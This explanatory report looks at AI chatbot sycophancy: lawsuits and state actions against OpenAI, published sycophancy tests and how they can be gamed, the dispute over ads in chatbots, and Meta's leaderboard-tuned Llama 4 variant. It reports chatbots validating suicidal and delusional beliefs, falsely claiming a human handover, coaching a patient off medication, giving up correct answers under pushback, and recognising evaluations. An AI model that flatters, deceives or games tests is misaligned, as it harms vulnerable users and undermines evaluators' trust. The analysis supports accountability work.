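The family's *First Amended Complaint* relies mainly on product liability, the branch of law that covers faulty cars and medicines. Under strict liability, an injured person must prove that a defective design or a failure to warn of a danger caused the injury, but not that the maker was careless. The Raines also plead wrongful death, a breach of California's law on unfair business practices, and negligence, in case the court wants proof of carelessness. They want damages and a court order requiring safeguards, including age verification for all users, according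 to Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen’s Suicide*.

Suing over the design also helps the family avoid two defences that have long protected technology companies. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields websites from liability for what other people post on them, and the First Amendment protects speech. In recent social media cases, courts have distinguished claims about a platform's own design or failure to warn from claims about published content, and have let some of the design and warning claims proceed. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* explains that plaintiffs are now trying the same approach against AI companies. They still have to persuade a court that a chatbot is a "product", since product liability covers goods more readily than services.

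OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but said Adam's full chat history showed that ChatGPT had not caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he first used it. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* also quotes OpenAI's argument that his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm.

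The earlier suicidal thoughts are a serious point but not a decisive one, because under California law a defect need only be a substantial factor in an injury, not its sole cause. The referrals to help are also compatible with the family's account, since a chatbot can recommend a hotline many times and still undo the effect by agreeing in between that life is meaningless. Both points have to be weighed against the whole record.

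OpenAI's claim that the use was unforeseeable looks weaker. After the Raines sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the New York Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She was recalling debates about companion apps in 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so a jury might not treat her remark as evidence about GPT-4o. But her remark suggests that documents from the period could hurt OpenAI.

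No jury had heard the case by October 2026. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped it with 11 other suits over ChatGPT so that one judge could handle them all. OpenAI supported the grouping and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order also paused all 12 cases until a judge was assigned to the group. Grouping lets the plaintiffs share the work of going through OpenAI's records, but the Raines, who had sued first, now had to wait for everyone else.

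### The suits that followed

The same court file includes a memorandum by the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which represent the plaintiffs in seven lawsuits from November 2025. They argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependency, partly through "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions". Sycophancy is one part of the alleged defect, along with memory, human-like mannerisms and constant availability, so a jury could find for the plaintiffs without deciding how much of the harm came from flattery.

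Four of the seven suits concern the deaths of people aged 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, allege that ChatGPT validated and romanticised his suicidal thinking. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), they also allege that it claimed to be handing him over to a human when no human was there. The false handover would be a defect even in a chatbot that was not sycophantic.

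Allan Brooks is one of the three plaintiffs in this group suing over harm to themselves. ChatGPT persuaded Brooks, a corporate recruiter from the Toronto area, that he had invented a mathematical formula capable of breaking the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. His case concerns sycophancy more directly than most of the others, because the chatbot's main alleged fault was telling him that a worthless idea was brilliant. ChatGPT also praised the silly business plans that people shared in screenshots in April 2025, but those people had submitted them as jokes, whereas Brooks believed the praise.

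Brooks may also find it harder to win. In December 2025 a federal court in New York dismissed claims that DraftKings, a gambling company, had designed its service to be addictive. According to Mondaq, the court held that product liability under New York law requires a physical injury. That ruling does not bind a court in California, but Brooks's case raises much the same problem. If American courts generally require a physical injury, companies will have little to fear from lawsuits by people whom their chatbots have deluded but not physically injured.

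Some of the later plaintiffs never used the chatbot that they say harmed them. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Her estate alleges in state court that ChatGPT told him he was a "warrior with divine purpose". His own estate is suing in federal court and says the chatbot confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss that suit because it overlapped with the state one. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He found the two estates' claims different enough for both to continue, which means that one set of conversations can expose OpenAI to several claims. He did not rule on whether ChatGPT was to blame.

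A woman suing as Jane Doe makes a similar allegation about a former partner who stalked her. She says that GPT-4o fed his belief that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnoea, and called him a "level 10 in sanity" when people close to him urged him to see a professional. In her complaint, quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026), she also alleges that OpenAI's automated system closed his account over dangerous content and that an employee reopened it the next day. If this is true, the company had a warning about this particular man, which would make it much harder to call the harm unforeseeable.

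In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death that February. They allege that GPT-4o planned her withdrawal from her medication, advised her not to tell her doctor, and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have revealed the problem. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and pointed out that it had since discontinued the model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the day after she died, but retiring a model limits only future claims, not existing ones.

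People outside these negotiations and courtrooms do not yet know how much such conduct costs companies. The closest thing to a precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case over the death of a teenager who had used a companion chatbot. In May 2025 the court allowed the claims about defective design and failure to warn to proceed. The parties later settled on undisclosed terms before the court reached the merits. Companies learned that such a claim can survive long enough to be worth settling, but not how much they should expect to pay.

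### What regulators have asked for

On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, asking how their chatbots affect children and teenagers when they act as companions. The companies had to explain how they make money from engagement, how they test for harm before and after release, and what they tell users and parents. The FTC used a power that lets it collect information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its question about engagement is closely related to the commercial motive for flattery, but the orders did not require any company to make its chatbot less agreeable.

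California went further a month later, on 13 October, when its governor signed Senate Bill 243. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. None of these duties concerns flattery, so an operator could comply with all of them and still offer a sycophantic chatbot.

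In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general, who enforce consumer law, wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and xAI, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to test for such outputs before releasing a model, to let independent auditors publish findings without the company's approval, and to tell users directly if they had been exposed to harmful outputs. Georgetown Law had raised the last point in July, when it asked how OpenAI had told people who received the April 2025 answers that those answers raised safety concerns. The attorneys general's letter covered adults as well as children and was not limited to self-harm, but it was a request, and ignoring it was not in itself illegal.

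Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. The states also cite some models' sycophancy as evidence that the company was manipulating users to increase engagement and build dependency.

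These eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they amount to one legal argument in eight courts. OpenAI may still have to defend itself in each state, and losing one suit would probably encourage the plaintiffs in the others.

State suits could also avoid the hardest parts of private ones, in which a family must connect a chatbot's answers with a particular death. A state that accuses a company of deceptive advertising can generally seek penalties by showing that the claims were misleading, without proving what caused each user's injury. In *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) describe the core allegation, which the states have yet to prove, as being that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed vulnerable users to serious risks.

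### How strongly the law discourages flattery

Lawsuits can address harms that market pressure does not. A user who enjoys being told that he has uncovered a conspiracy will not complain, but his mother's estate or his former girlfriend can sue. Such suits make the chatbot's behaviour more likely to be exposed, because they give people who never liked the product a reason to investigate it.

Lawsuits also make it easier to trace harm to a decision. Plaintiffs can ask a court to order the company to hand over internal messages, such as the Slack discussion of sycophancy before the April 2025 update, and can question employees under oath. The lawyers in the coordinated cases expect to examine terabytes of data. A company may dislike what its records reveal even if it wins at trial, and it can avoid that only by settling early or keeping its conduct defensible.

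The main weakness of lawsuits is that they hold companies liable for injury rather than for flattery itself. Suppose a chatbot wrongly sides with a million people in arguments with their partners. Some of the relationships may suffer, but hardly anyone could prove that the chatbot was responsible, and few would have a loss large enough to interest a lawyer. The cases that reach court involve death, violence or severe delusion. A company can reduce its exposure to those cases by detecting crises, without making its chatbot less agreeable in everyday conversations.

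OpenAI's later safeguards partly fit that pattern. By November 2025, ChatGPT was encouraging breaks during long sessions, the company was searching conversations for discussions of suicide, and parents could receive alerts if their children indicated plans to harm themselves. These protections are worthwhile, but they do not stop the model from endorsing a bad business plan. GPT-5, which validated people less, came out 19 days before the Raines sued, so their lawsuit cannot have caused that change. OpenAI says it will keep improving its technology whatever happens in court, so it is hard to tell how much any lawsuit has changed.

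The slow pace of lawsuits also weakens the incentive. The Raines' complaint concerns conduct in early 2025, and they had no verdict 18 months after their son's death. The growth target in OpenAI's "Code Orange" memo was due within three months. An employee who might miss such a target has an obvious reason to discount a judgment that may arrive in several years, for an unknown amount, when they may have left the company.

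California's law contains a remedy that could deal with small, widespread harms. A person injured by a violation can claim $1,000 or their actual losses, whichever is greater. If 100,000 people each showed some injury, the company would owe at least $100 million, even if none of them had lost much money. But the remedy applies only to the duties in the law, such as disclosure and the procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. To extend it to ordinary flattery, legislators would have to define flattery precisely enough for a court to recognise, and researchers still disagree about how to distinguish warmth from sycophancy.

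States can also act less directly, through consumer law. If a company has publicly promised that its chatbot will be honest, or claimed to have reduced its sycophancy, a state can compare that statement with the product without defining the right amount of praise. Companies therefore have a reason to keep such promises, though cautious lawyers also have a reason to word them vaguely.

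## Published sycophancy tests and promises about advertising

A company risks little by promising an honest chatbot if nobody can measure whether it keeps the promise. Published sycophancy scores give customers more definite evidence. In early 2026 Anthropic tried another approach and promised to keep advertising out of its chatbot, Claude. Avoiding sycophancy or advertising can win customers only if they can recognise that restraint and competitors can't easily fake it.

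### How a sycophancy test works

In some tests, the tester submits the same material twice and changes only what the user says about it. For example, a user might send a chatbot an argument for closing a town's main street to cars, say they support the idea, and ask for a mark out of ten. In a separate conversation, the user sends the same argument but says they oppose the idea. If the chatbot gives 8 the first time and 5 the second, the 3-point gap shows how far the user's opinion swayed its judgement. The tester repeats this with many arguments and averages the gaps.

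The test is convenient because the tester doesn't have to decide what mark the argument deserves. But a chatbot that flatters everyone by giving every argument 9, whoever sends it, has a gap of zero and passes.

Other tests measure how often a chatbot changes a correct answer when the user objects. If it answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly but keeps only 60 of those answers after the user objects, it has abandoned a third of its correct answers. A chatbot that never changed an answer would get a perfect score, so a good test also includes objections to wrong answers, which the chatbot should change.

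SycEval, a sycophancy test from 2025, covered mathematics and medicine. Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave way in 58% of the exchanges. The researchers counted a change as "progressive" if it led to the right answer and "regressive" if it led to a wrong one. About 44% of exchanges were progressive and 15% regressive, so most of the 58% consists of chatbots correcting their mistakes, which is not a fault.

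The wording of the challenge also affected the result. Simply telling the model that it was wrong produced the most changes to correct answers, while a rebuttal with a citation produced the most changes to incorrect ones. A tester can therefore make the same model look more or less sycophantic by choosing how the simulated user argues.

### What the developers report

OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its launch checks in April 2025, but it published figures when it released GPT-5 that August. On a fixed set of conversations, GPT-4o scored 14.5, the standard GPT-5 model 5.2 and its reasoning version 4, according to Wizwand. Lower is better, so these are reductions of 64% and 72%. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* records that sycophancy was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying ones in early A/B tests. The match between the results from real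 users and the prepared test is reassuring, because a model that had merely learned to pass the test would probably have improved less in ordinary use. But OpenAI designed both measurements and graded its own product.

A company has less reason to be lenient when it tests a competitor's models than when it tests its own. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their safety tests on each other's models and published the results in August. Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it examined, including its own, except OpenAI's o3. In some simulated conversations, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 questioned a user's apparently delusional beliefs but began to encourage them a few turns later. This result is more believable because Anthropic reported it about its own leading model. OpenAI's tests focused on other problems, such as invented facts and susceptibility to manipulation,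 so they did not include an equivalent sycophancy test of Claude.

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that lets anyone run automated audits of a chatbot. One AI model plays the user from a written scenario and talks to the chatbot under test, and another model grades the transcript. Anthropic later reported that its three Claude 4.5 models scored 70 to 85% lower than Claude Opus 4.1 in its automated audits for sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. It also reported that they did better on Petri's sycophancy measure than every other leading model it tested that November.

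Anthropic also ran a harder test, in which the new models had to continue real conversations that an older Claude had handled badly. It acknowledged that the new models had considerable room for improvement on this test, and suggested that there is a trade-off between warmth and resistance to sycophancy. A customer who saw only the Petri comparison would have formed a more favourable impression of the models.

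The figures in recent system cards, in which developers report their tests of a new model, are less helpful. The November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists sycophancy among the subjects Anthropic investigated. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 on user wellbeing, but this category is much broader, so the result is weak evidence about everyday flattery.

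OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with seven main points about the safety of the company's most powerful model. None of them is about sycophancy, and the sections on model safety, health, factual errors and deception don't include a sycophancy score. The card reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in long simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, which is welcome because GPT-5.6 Sol had declined on self-harm. But the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna showed no significant change from the models they replaced, and free users get Luna.

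OpenAI also retested conversations in which users had reported a factual error and found that Astra made substantially fewer mistakes. This is a useful test of accuracy but a poor test of sycophancy, because users are unlikely to report an error when the chatbot has just confirmed their false belief.

The closest the card comes to a sycophancy test is an experiment on whether a second model, reading Astra's written reasoning, could tell when a hint in the prompt had influenced Astra's answer. In a set of health questions called "Patient Opinion", the added material shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning appeared to justify them independently. Astra's final answers acknowledged the added material more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI treats this as evidence about monitoring, but the same experiment could test for sycophancy by measuring how far the answers moved towards the patient's view.

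### What outsiders found in 2026

On 16 November 2026, researchers from University College London presented a study commissioned by UNESCO at the COP31 climate summit. They asked 15 models about climate science and then disputed the correct answers. The models were right about 90% of the time when the questions were neutral, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under repeated objections, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims*. All 15 models eventually endorsed a false claim, though this count includes any model that did so even once.

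News outlets disagreed about what the study's most quoted figure, "eight out of 10", meant. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* reported that models moved away from the facts eight times out of ten when users mildly disagreed. TechCentral.ie's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* reported the figure as the share of models that changed their answers. According to IBTimes UK, it means that in eight out of ten of the cases where a model ended up with a wrong answer, the model gave way at the first mild objection.

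Only the last of the three readings fits the other results well. If models had abandoned 80% of their correct answers at the first objection, accuracy would have fallen from 90% to about 18%, but it ended between 55% and 59%. Models therefore lost a little over a third of their correct answers in all, and roughly three in ten at the first objection. This is still a serious failure for a reference tool, but a much smaller one than a reader of the headlines would think.

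TechRadar's *I tried arguing with AI about climate change* describes a milder result. A reporter asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot four questions about the climate, then made false claims, posed as an expert and cited a made-up study. All three mostly kept to the science. When the reporter appealed to emotion and threatened to leave, ChatGPT apologised for being "too defensive" and said the reporter's claims had merit. Gemini also apologised and called the reporter's views valid, while Copilot politely held its position and asked for sources. The three chatbots would score about equally on a test of the final facts alone, but Copilot would score much higher than the others if the test also penalised unearned validation.

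One reporter's conversations show that a chatbot can keep stating a fact correctly while praising the user's mistaken point. A user who remembers only the praise may leave more confident in the mistake. The conversations can't establish how often any of this happens.

Chatbots can also change their answers before a user objects. Global Witness, a campaign group, compared chatbots' answers to two imaginary users, one who trusted science and one who did not. According to The Nerve, it found that the answers varied greatly with the information a chatbot had about the user, and that xAI's Grok led users towards climate conspiracy theories. A test that starts each conversation with a blank history would not detect this variation.

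### Why a single ranking would mislead

In OpenAI's own test, GPT-5 is much less sycophantic than GPT-4o, the model that became notorious for flattery. But Wizwand's *Sycophancy detection on SYCON-Bench raw n=100*, a table of results from April 2026, lists a sycophancy rate of 53 for the later GPT-5.2 and only 34 for GPT-4o, so anyone using it to choose between the two would pick GPT-4o. Google's Gemini 3 Flash has the highest rate among models near the top of the table, at 68, and Meta's small Llama 4 Scout has a rate of 16.

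The two results need not contradict each other. GPT-5.2 is a different model from GPT-5, and a model can stop praising people extravagantly but still give way in an argument. The "n=100" in the table's title suggests 100 test items, so a rate near 50 would have a margin of error of about 10 points. Chance could explain the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1, whose rate was 48, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o.

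The tests also measure different things. The UNESCO study measures lost accuracy, Petri reports an AI judge's grade, and SycEval counts changed answers whether or not they improved, so a 31-point loss of accuracy can't be converted into a Petri grade. Even within one test, an extra instruction can change the result substantially. When researchers gave models false mathematical statements to prove, telling a DeepSeek model to check each statement first cut its sycophantic answers by 34%.

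A developer can truthfully claim the best score on one test while a competitor claims the best score on another. This makes it hard for an honest company to profit from its restraint, because customers have no common measure for recognising it.

### How a developer could game the test

The simplest way to game a sycophancy test is to train the chatbot never to change its answer when challenged. This raises its score if the test challenges only correct answers, but it makes the chatbot worse for users who have spotted a real mistake.

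Training directly on the score is less crude and can be well intentioned. OpenAI wrote in GPT-5's system card that it graded answers for sycophancy and used the grades as a reward in training. This is a sensible way to reduce flattery, but the model learns to avoid what the grader recognises, so a later test with a similar grader will exaggerate the improvement. Adler raised a similar worry after the April 2025 withdrawal. Open tools such as Petri have a related weakness because developers can train on the published scenarios.

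A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. The figure for GPT-5.5 at the high setting was 28%. OpenAI says that when a model reasons about how it will be graded, the results can be treated much like those of a contaminated test. Apollo was not testing for sycophancy, but a sycophancy test in which a simulated user insists for the fifth time that carbon dioxide is harmless is probably fairly easy to recognise.

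A developer could also test one version of a chatbot and sell another. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) found that training chatbots to sound warmer made them up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs. They retrained five models and compared each with its original version, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026). ChatGPT's friendlier personalities are optional settings, and OpenAI may create them differently, so the figures don't directly apply to them. But customers can learn little about a friendly version from the plain model's score until somebody tests the friendly version too.

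Finally, a developer can stop publishing its sycophancy scores. OpenAI reported one when it had a large improvement to show but reported none for Astra, so readers can't tell whether the company had bad news or just different priorities. To prevent this, an outside body would have to test every major chatbot as customers receive it, including its memory and personality settings, with questions that developers haven't seen. It would also have to publish a result for each brand, because an average across 15 models, like the UNESCO study's headline figure, reflects badly on the whole industry but doesn't show customers which product is best.

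### The advertising dispute

Advertisements in a chatbot are visible to anyone who uses it, while few people read system cards. OpenAI, which had delayed its advertising work during the "code red" of December 2025, announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test ads in the United States. The ads would appear in the free service and the cheap Go plan, but not in the Plus, Pro or business plans.

OpenAI published principles along with the plan. It said it would label ads, keep them separate from answers, and not let them influence what ChatGPT said. Advertisers would not see users' conversations, and ads would not appear to users under 18 or next to sensitive subjects such as mental health. The company also promised not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, which is the promise most relevant to flattery.

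Anthropic answered on 4 February with *Claude is a space to think*, promising to keep Claude free of ads, sponsored links and product placements that users had not asked for. It argued that advertising would give it a reason to prolong conversations, although the most useful conversation might be a short one. It gave the example of a user who mentions sleeping badly, and said that an assistant with advertisers would have to consider whether there was something to sell as well as what was causing the problem.

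Four days later Anthropic made the same case in commercials during the Super Bowl, the most expensive advertising slot on American television. The campaign's slogan was "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." The commercials showed people seeking advice from an actor who spoke like a chatbot and broke off to recommend a product. In one, a man wants to communicate better with his mother, and the actor recommends a dating site for meeting older women.

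Altman wrote on X that the commercials were funny but "clearly dishonest", because OpenAI's principles ruled out ads of that kind. He added that more people used ChatGPT for free in Texas than used Claude in the whole country, and accused Anthropic of serving an expensive product to rich people. He had a point on both counts, since OpenAI had promised to keep sales pitches out of its answers and has to fund free access for hundreds of millions of people somehow.

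Anthropic's better argument was about how advertising would change a company over time. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI that month, made the same argument more carefully in the New York Times. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but feared that later ones would not, because OpenAI was building a business that gave it strong incentives to override its own rules.

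### What each source of income rewards

With advertising, extra use can bring in money directly. If an answer costs 1 cent to produce and ads earn an average of 3 cents per answer (both figures are invented), every further question adds 2 cents of profit, whether or not the user needed to ask it. Cheng and colleagues remarked of flattery that "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and this applies especially to such a business.

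A $20-a-month subscriber pays the same however much they use the chatbot. If each answer costs the company 1 cent, it keeps $15 after 500 answers and $10 after 1,000, so it has no direct reason to prolong a conversation. But it needs the subscriber to renew, and someone who feels appreciated may be more likely to do so. OpenAI was worrying about daily users in 2025, before it carried any ads.

If an employer pays a fixed price per employee, extra use costs the developer money, as it does with a subscriber. If a software company pays for the amount of text a model processes, as most customers of Anthropic's and OpenAI's developer services do, longer answers earn the developer more. But the person paying is often not the person being flattered, and business customers can more easily notice waste because they can compare the bill with the work done.

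Anthropic's reliance on subscriptions and business customers therefore weakens its motive to keep people talking, but does not remove its motive to please them. It could keep its advertising promise and still sell a sycophantic chatbot. OpenAI could also keep its promise about time spent while its chatbot flattered users. The "Code Orange" target was for the number of daily ChatGPT users, so the company could pursue it without trying to lengthen conversations.

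### Whether the campaign won customers

The campaign seems to have attracted users, at least briefly. Claude's daily users rose by 11% after the game and visits to its website by 6.5%, according to a BNP Paribas analysis reported by CNBC. ChatGPT's daily users rose by 2.7% and Gemini's by 1.4% over the same period, so perhaps 8 or 9 percentage points of Claude's gain were specific to Claude.

Some of the increase may have come from Claude Opus 4.6, a new model that Anthropic released three days before the game. Any product advertised to more than 100 million people would also probably attract some curious visitors, whatever it promised. Claude started with a far smaller audience than ChatGPT, so it could have gained 11% with hardly any loss for OpenAI. To show that restraint won customers, Anthropic would need to know how many of the newcomers stayed and whether they came because of the promise.

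OpenAI began its advertising test on 9 February, the day after the Super Bowl. It had announced the test in January, so this broke no promise. Anthropic also left room to change its policy, saying it would explain its reasons openly if it ever had to revisit it.

Anthropic's promise is easy to check, because a single sponsored link in Claude would break it. OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence answers is much harder to check. Testers could borrow from the sycophancy tests by asking ChatGPT the same question with and without ads and comparing the products it recommends. But the plans with and without ads don't always use the same model, so a difference could come from the model instead of the advertisers. OpenAI could allow a fair comparison by giving independent testers the same model with and without ads.

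## Meta's special version of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena

A public test helps customers only if the company enters the model it offers them. On Saturday 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and promoted it with a Chatbot Arena score of 1417, second to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Meta had earned that score with a different version of Maverick, which was tuned for conversation and which nobody could download. TechCrunch reported the difference the next day. A week after the launch, the released version ranked 32nd.

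### Why the ranking mattered to Meta

Llama models are open-weight, so people can download them and run them on their own machines, subject to Meta's licence. A high rank could persuade developers to build on Llama rather than on a rival, though it would not bring Meta subscriptions for a model it gives away.

Meta had reason to worry about those developers. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had attracted great attention with its own open-weight model. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) cites a report in The Information that Meta had repeatedly postponed Llama 4 because it fell short of the company's expectations. The researcher Nathan Lambert described the Arena score as the flagship result of the release in Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025).

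A self-described former Meta engineer, commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, blamed a habit of making small changes to improve a metric. The commenter argued that this works in advertising because the metrics there closely match what Meta wants. A leaderboard score is a less reliable measure of whether a model is useful. Nobody has confirmed that the commenter worked at Meta, but the explanation fits what happened.

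### How outsiders found out

Meta partly disclosed the substitution. The opening summary of Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) credited Maverick with the best performance for its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", and invited readers to download Maverick a few lines later. The small print on Meta's chart added that the Arena version was "optimized for conversationality". A careful reader could work out that there were two versions, but Meta never said plainly that the score did not apply to the downloadable one.

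The cost claim was also misleading, because it combined one version's score with the price of running another. Hosting companies charge by the amount of text a model produces, so the Arena version, which wrote much longer answers, would probably have cost more per answer.

Users also noticed that Maverick's answers were long-winded and full of emojis on Chatbot Arena but quite different on other services, even with the instructions that Meta recommended. Willison told The Verge that the model's second place had impressed him and that he regretted not reading the small print. He said the score was "completely worthless" to him because he could not use the model that had received it.

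In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) later measured how much the two versions differed. They took prompts and answers that LMArena had published from the Arena version, gave the same prompts to the released model, and had a Google model judge which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait. A trait's score is, in effect, the share of pairs in which the Arena version showed it more, minus the share in which the released version did.

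The Arena version scored 0.97 for verbosity, so it gave the wordier answer in at least 97% of pairs. It scored 0.96 for bold and italic text, and 0.95 for both enthusiasm and actively engaging with the user. It also followed requests for a particular output format slightly less strictly. These differences are far too large to be due to chance variation in the questions people asked.

Findeis and colleagues also applied their method to 10,000 Arena conversations from the summer of 2024 to find out what voters liked. Voters chose the better-formatted answer by a margin of 17 percentage points, the wordier one by 16 and the more factually correct one by 11. The margin for correctness may be smaller partly because both answers are often correct. Voters had a fairly mild preference for long answers, but Meta's special version gave long answers almost every time.

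People could make this comparison because Meta had released Maverick's weights. Anyone who doubted the score could run the released model and check whether it behaved like the one on Chatbot Arena. A company that releases its model's weights is therefore more likely to be caught if it enters a different model in a public test.

### LMArena's response

LMArena criticised Meta within two days of the release, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). It wrote that Meta's interpretation of LMArena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made clearer that the entry, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was a model customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the entry's contests, with the prompts, both answers and the votes, and promised to test the downloadable model separately.

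LMArena shared some of the responsibility. Its rules did not expressly forbid customised models, and Meta had included "Experimental" in the entry's name, as Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out. Meta had also tested 27 private variants on the site before the launch, so LMArena was used to receiving versions unavailable to the public. It promised to tighten its policies, in effect admitting that they had not ruled out what Meta did.

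Publishing the votes was more useful than the statement, because readers could see what had won. One commenter on Mowshowitz's newsletter struggled to find an answer from the Arena version that did not open by praising the user's question. The commenter also complained that users might have to read 500 words of jokes and padding before reaching the answer, and suspected that this helped the model because voters would overlook a mistake buried in a long text. The explanation about voters is a guess, but the later measurements support the complaint about length.

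Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data to AI developers, published an example of a wrong answer winning on Chatbot Arena. A user had asked about cake pans. The winning answer said that a round 9-inch pan was the same size as a rectangular 9-by-13-inch one, while the losing answer correctly said that they differed. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches, little more than half the rectangular pan's 117. Surge thinks the wrong answer won because it looked more confident.

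Surge did not identify either answer as Maverick's, so the example concerns the voters rather than Meta's model. Surge also hand-picked the example, and it profits if developers distrust free public votes. It reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, but a disagreement about which answer is better doesn't always mean that the voter chose a false one. Surge reports that the Arena version of Maverick responded to "what time is it?" with bullet points, bold text and emojis but no answer, although a chatbot without a clock could have said in one sentence that it did not know.

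### How good the released model was

LMArena's separate test of the released Maverick showed how misleading the advertised score had been. By 12 April the released model ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta’s Maverick model* noted that it ranked below older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

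Maverick's fall from 2nd to 32nd is better evidence about Meta's advertising than about the released model's ability. The scores of neighbouring models were often very close, and other good models also ranked low. The Decoder found both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were widely used, below the older Qwen 2.5.

Presentation also contributed to the Arena version's high rank. When LMArena adjusted for length and formatting, the version fell from second place to fifth. The adjustment didn't cover emojis or tone, which also seem to have helped it. Fifth place was still much better than 32nd, so either the tuning had improved the answers in other ways or the adjustment missed much of what made them appealing.

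The released model did better on tests that did not depend on votes. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th of the 101 models the research organisation was tracking when the model was released. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several standard tests into one index, gave it 49 points, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet but behind DeepSeek's V3, which had 53. Lambert thought the released model was "quite smart", with a reasonable tone.

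Maverick did much worse with long documents. In a Fiction.live test about the plots of long stories, it answered 28.1% of questions correctly when the text was 120,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), compared with 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The smaller Llama 4 Scout scored 15.6%, although Meta had advertised it as able to handle 10 million tokens. Developers therefore had good reason to be disappointed in Llama 4, regardless of what Meta had done on Chatbot Arena.

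### Meta's explanations

Meta's spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, told The Verge that the company experimented with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was a chat-optimised version that "also performs well on LMArena". She added that Meta had released its open-source version and looked forward to seeing how developers customised it. Her comments explained why the special version existed, but not why Meta had used its score to promote another model.

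Meanwhile, a rumour spread that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the questions in standard tests. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied it, writing, "that's simply not true and we would never do that". He said people were seeing uneven quality because the services running the models had not yet set them up properly. Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready, and he expected the setup to take several days.

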